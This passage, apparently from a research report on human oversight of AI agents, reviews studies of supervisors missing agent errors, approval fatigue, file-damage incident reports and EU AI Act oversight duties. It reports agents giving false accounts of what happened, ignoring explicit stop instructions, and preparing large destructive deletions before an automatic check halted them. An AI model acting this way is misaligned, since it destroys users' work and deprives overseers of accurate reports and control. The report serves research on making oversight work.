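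A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second group had only six people.

A better display might help people find the right thing to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, explored this in three studies of 12 people each, using a browser agent called Magentic-UI. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none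 of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People recognised wrong answers as wrong 39 per cent of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the mistakes made in carrying it out.

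In the third study, the researchers linked such a list to the agent's detailed record and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four. Overall accuracy rose from 73 per cent with the old display to 77 per cent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46 per cent) with each display.

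When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, possibly because the display relied on the agent's own account. If that account wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it.

### Reports of damaged files

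In laboratory tasks, nobody loses anything that matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. These reports suggest that approval fatigue does much of its harm by leading people to switch the prompts off. A study of how carefully people read each prompt would not detect this.

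The reports also show the limits of relying on the agent to call for help. In 68 per cent of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in 11 per cent it gave a false account of what had happened. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harm could not be fully repaired.

Public reports cannot show how often agents cause damage, and they make failures look easier to notice than they are. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 per cent of the cases where the timing was known, but a user who never notices a loss will not report it.

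### How far the comparison with vehicles holds

An agent can wait an hour at an approval prompt, so its supervisor, unlike a driver taking over a car, rarely has to respond within seconds. Even with enough time, the supervisor can give the wrong answer, as the remote assistant did in the Austin school bus incident.

Someone supervising an agent often sees only the agent's description of what it did, whereas a test driver can see the road. In the first Magentic-UI study, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The basket contained two, but the participant believed the log. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that an attacker was using an agent to deceive them. It also cites work showing that the action a person approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

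The volume of agent output also makes checking difficult. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes on average to judge one answer. At that pace, checking 100 answers would take more than six hours, and the reviewer might still accept nearly half of the wrong ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce plans, commands and messages faster than people can meaningfully review them. They add that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice. This is a position paper, but the experiments above support its general point.

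Other findings about drivers apply better to people supervising AI agents. In both settings, failures are rare, people relax after a run of successes, and an update can change which errors they should expect. Research on cars is therefore more useful for predicting when supervisors will stop checking than for deciding how much time they need.

Pausing an agent also cannot undo what it has already done, such as sending a password to a stranger or an email to a customer. One command can do a great deal of damage before anyone reacts. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. An automatic check stopped the commands before they ran, but a person watching the results would have been too late to stop them.

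Pausing an agent can also cause harm if it leaves a job half done, for example when the agent has deleted customer records from one database but not yet copied them to another.

With a large team of agents, the supervisor may not know which one to pause. For illustration, suppose 50 agents each take an action every 10 seconds, and a person needs 20 seconds to understand each action. The team takes 300 actions a minute, and the person can examine three, or 1 per cent. Stopping only the agent that made a mistake leaves the others building on that mistake, but stopping all 50 whenever something looks odd would make the team nearly useless.

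### Designing an exploratory deployment

The best place for a prompt is before an irreversible step, which the agent should take only if somebody approves it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would stop only about eight times. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, and the right list of irreversible actions will depend on the job. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if there is no backup.

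Developers can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes in the other three for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user decisions than the usual setup and was as successful. Because it cannot undo the disclosure of a secret to an agent, it prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

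Asking about fewer actions can catch more failures, but only if the prompts that remain include enough of the dangerous ones. Selective prompting does better when:

share of dangerous actions it asks about × share caught when prompts are few > share caught when it asks about everything

Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and 5 per cent after many prompts. If these figures apply, a system that asks for approval of only some actions would do better in a long session than one that asks about every action, as long as it asked about at least 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. But even if it asked about all the dangerous actions, people would catch only 17 per cent of them, so reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself.

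Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores the same trade-off in a computer model. No human reviewers took part. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of prompts, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (prompts so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the modelled reviewer is 60 per cent reliable at the 45th prompt and reaches minimum reliability at the 65th. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer was asked about every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. Asking about 64 per cent of the actions was safest, but 42 per cent of the dangerous ones still got through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and that a human study is needed. Anthropic's results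 suggest that real reviewers start well below perfect reliability.

Each approval prompt should describe the consequences of the proposed action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing what an action will do and whether it is reversible, which the tools used by the practitioners in the study often left unclear. "Delete 214 files, 30 of which have no backup" is easier to judge than a line of code. In *Shall We Approve?*, an automatic approver improved greatly when it received a report of a command's effects, so this approach is promising for people too. It should be tested with them first, because the Magentic-UI studies suggest that a clearer display can raise confidence without lowering the miss rate.

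Seeded failures are a practical way to test supervisors, and they are much safer here than on a road because the software can show a false prompt without running anything. If 20 supervisors each receive one a day, a company will have 400 results after 20 working days. If the supervisors miss 10 per cent of them, that is enough to estimate the miss rate to within about three percentage points. The false prompts should appear at different points in a shift and include commands that look harmless. Supervisors who review finished work should also be tested with seeded defects, such as a missing refund, because someone who is good at refusing dangerous commands may be poor at finding defects.

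A company should repeat the test after each update to the model. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75 per cent of silent defects in one task and 8 per cent in another. If an update replaces errors like those in the first task with errors like those in the second, supervisors could miss a much larger share of them, even if the agent makes fewer errors overall. Until it has the new results, the company can limit the agent to actions that are easy to reverse.

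Supervisors also need a stop control that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction from the text available to the model while condensing a long session. Typing "stop" may therefore not be enough. The program that runs the agent's commands has to enforce the stop, and the agent should be unable to override it. Managers should also avoid counting interruptions against supervisors, because that gives them a reason to wait, as it does test drivers.

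Automatic safeguards should stay on even when a person is in charge. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and one user in the file study turned off an agent's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The safeguards should also fail in different ways. A check that reads commands may miss a malicious script, but a file system that holds back changes can still preserve the files the script tries to delete.

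Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests that another quick prompt would add little. Review is more likely to help if it is slower and done by someone who knows the system, has the expected effects in writing, and has time to test them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the law classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and interpret its output. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

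These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as a stand-alone high-risk system. Most of the coding and browser tasks in the experiments above would not be high-risk.

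Developers can meet the demands that concern control. They can build a stop button that works, and they can hold back an agent's changes so that a person can reject them. Only some actions can be undone, which is another reason for the agent to wait before taking the others.

There is much less evidence that people can meet the demands of detection and understanding. In the three experiments with agents, participants missed 46, 61 and 86 per cent of the errors or dangerous commands. Most participants were not trained overseers. Advanced programmers did better, which suggests that expertise helps, though they still missed about four in ten silent defects.

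Knowing about one's own bias may not help much either. In Skitka's crew experiment, training about typical errors did not reduce the number of missed events. After Dissanayake's participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their confidence still did not predict whether they had missed a defect.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind describe what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. A company could appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and still have a miss rate of 80 per cent. Ben Green made a similar criticism of government policies that require human oversight of algorithms.

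The requirement would be more concrete if companies planted failures and measured the share that overseers missed. If the overseers missed too many, the company would have to let the system do less without another safeguard. Companies with stand-alone high-risk systems have about a year to collect these figures before the duties apply.
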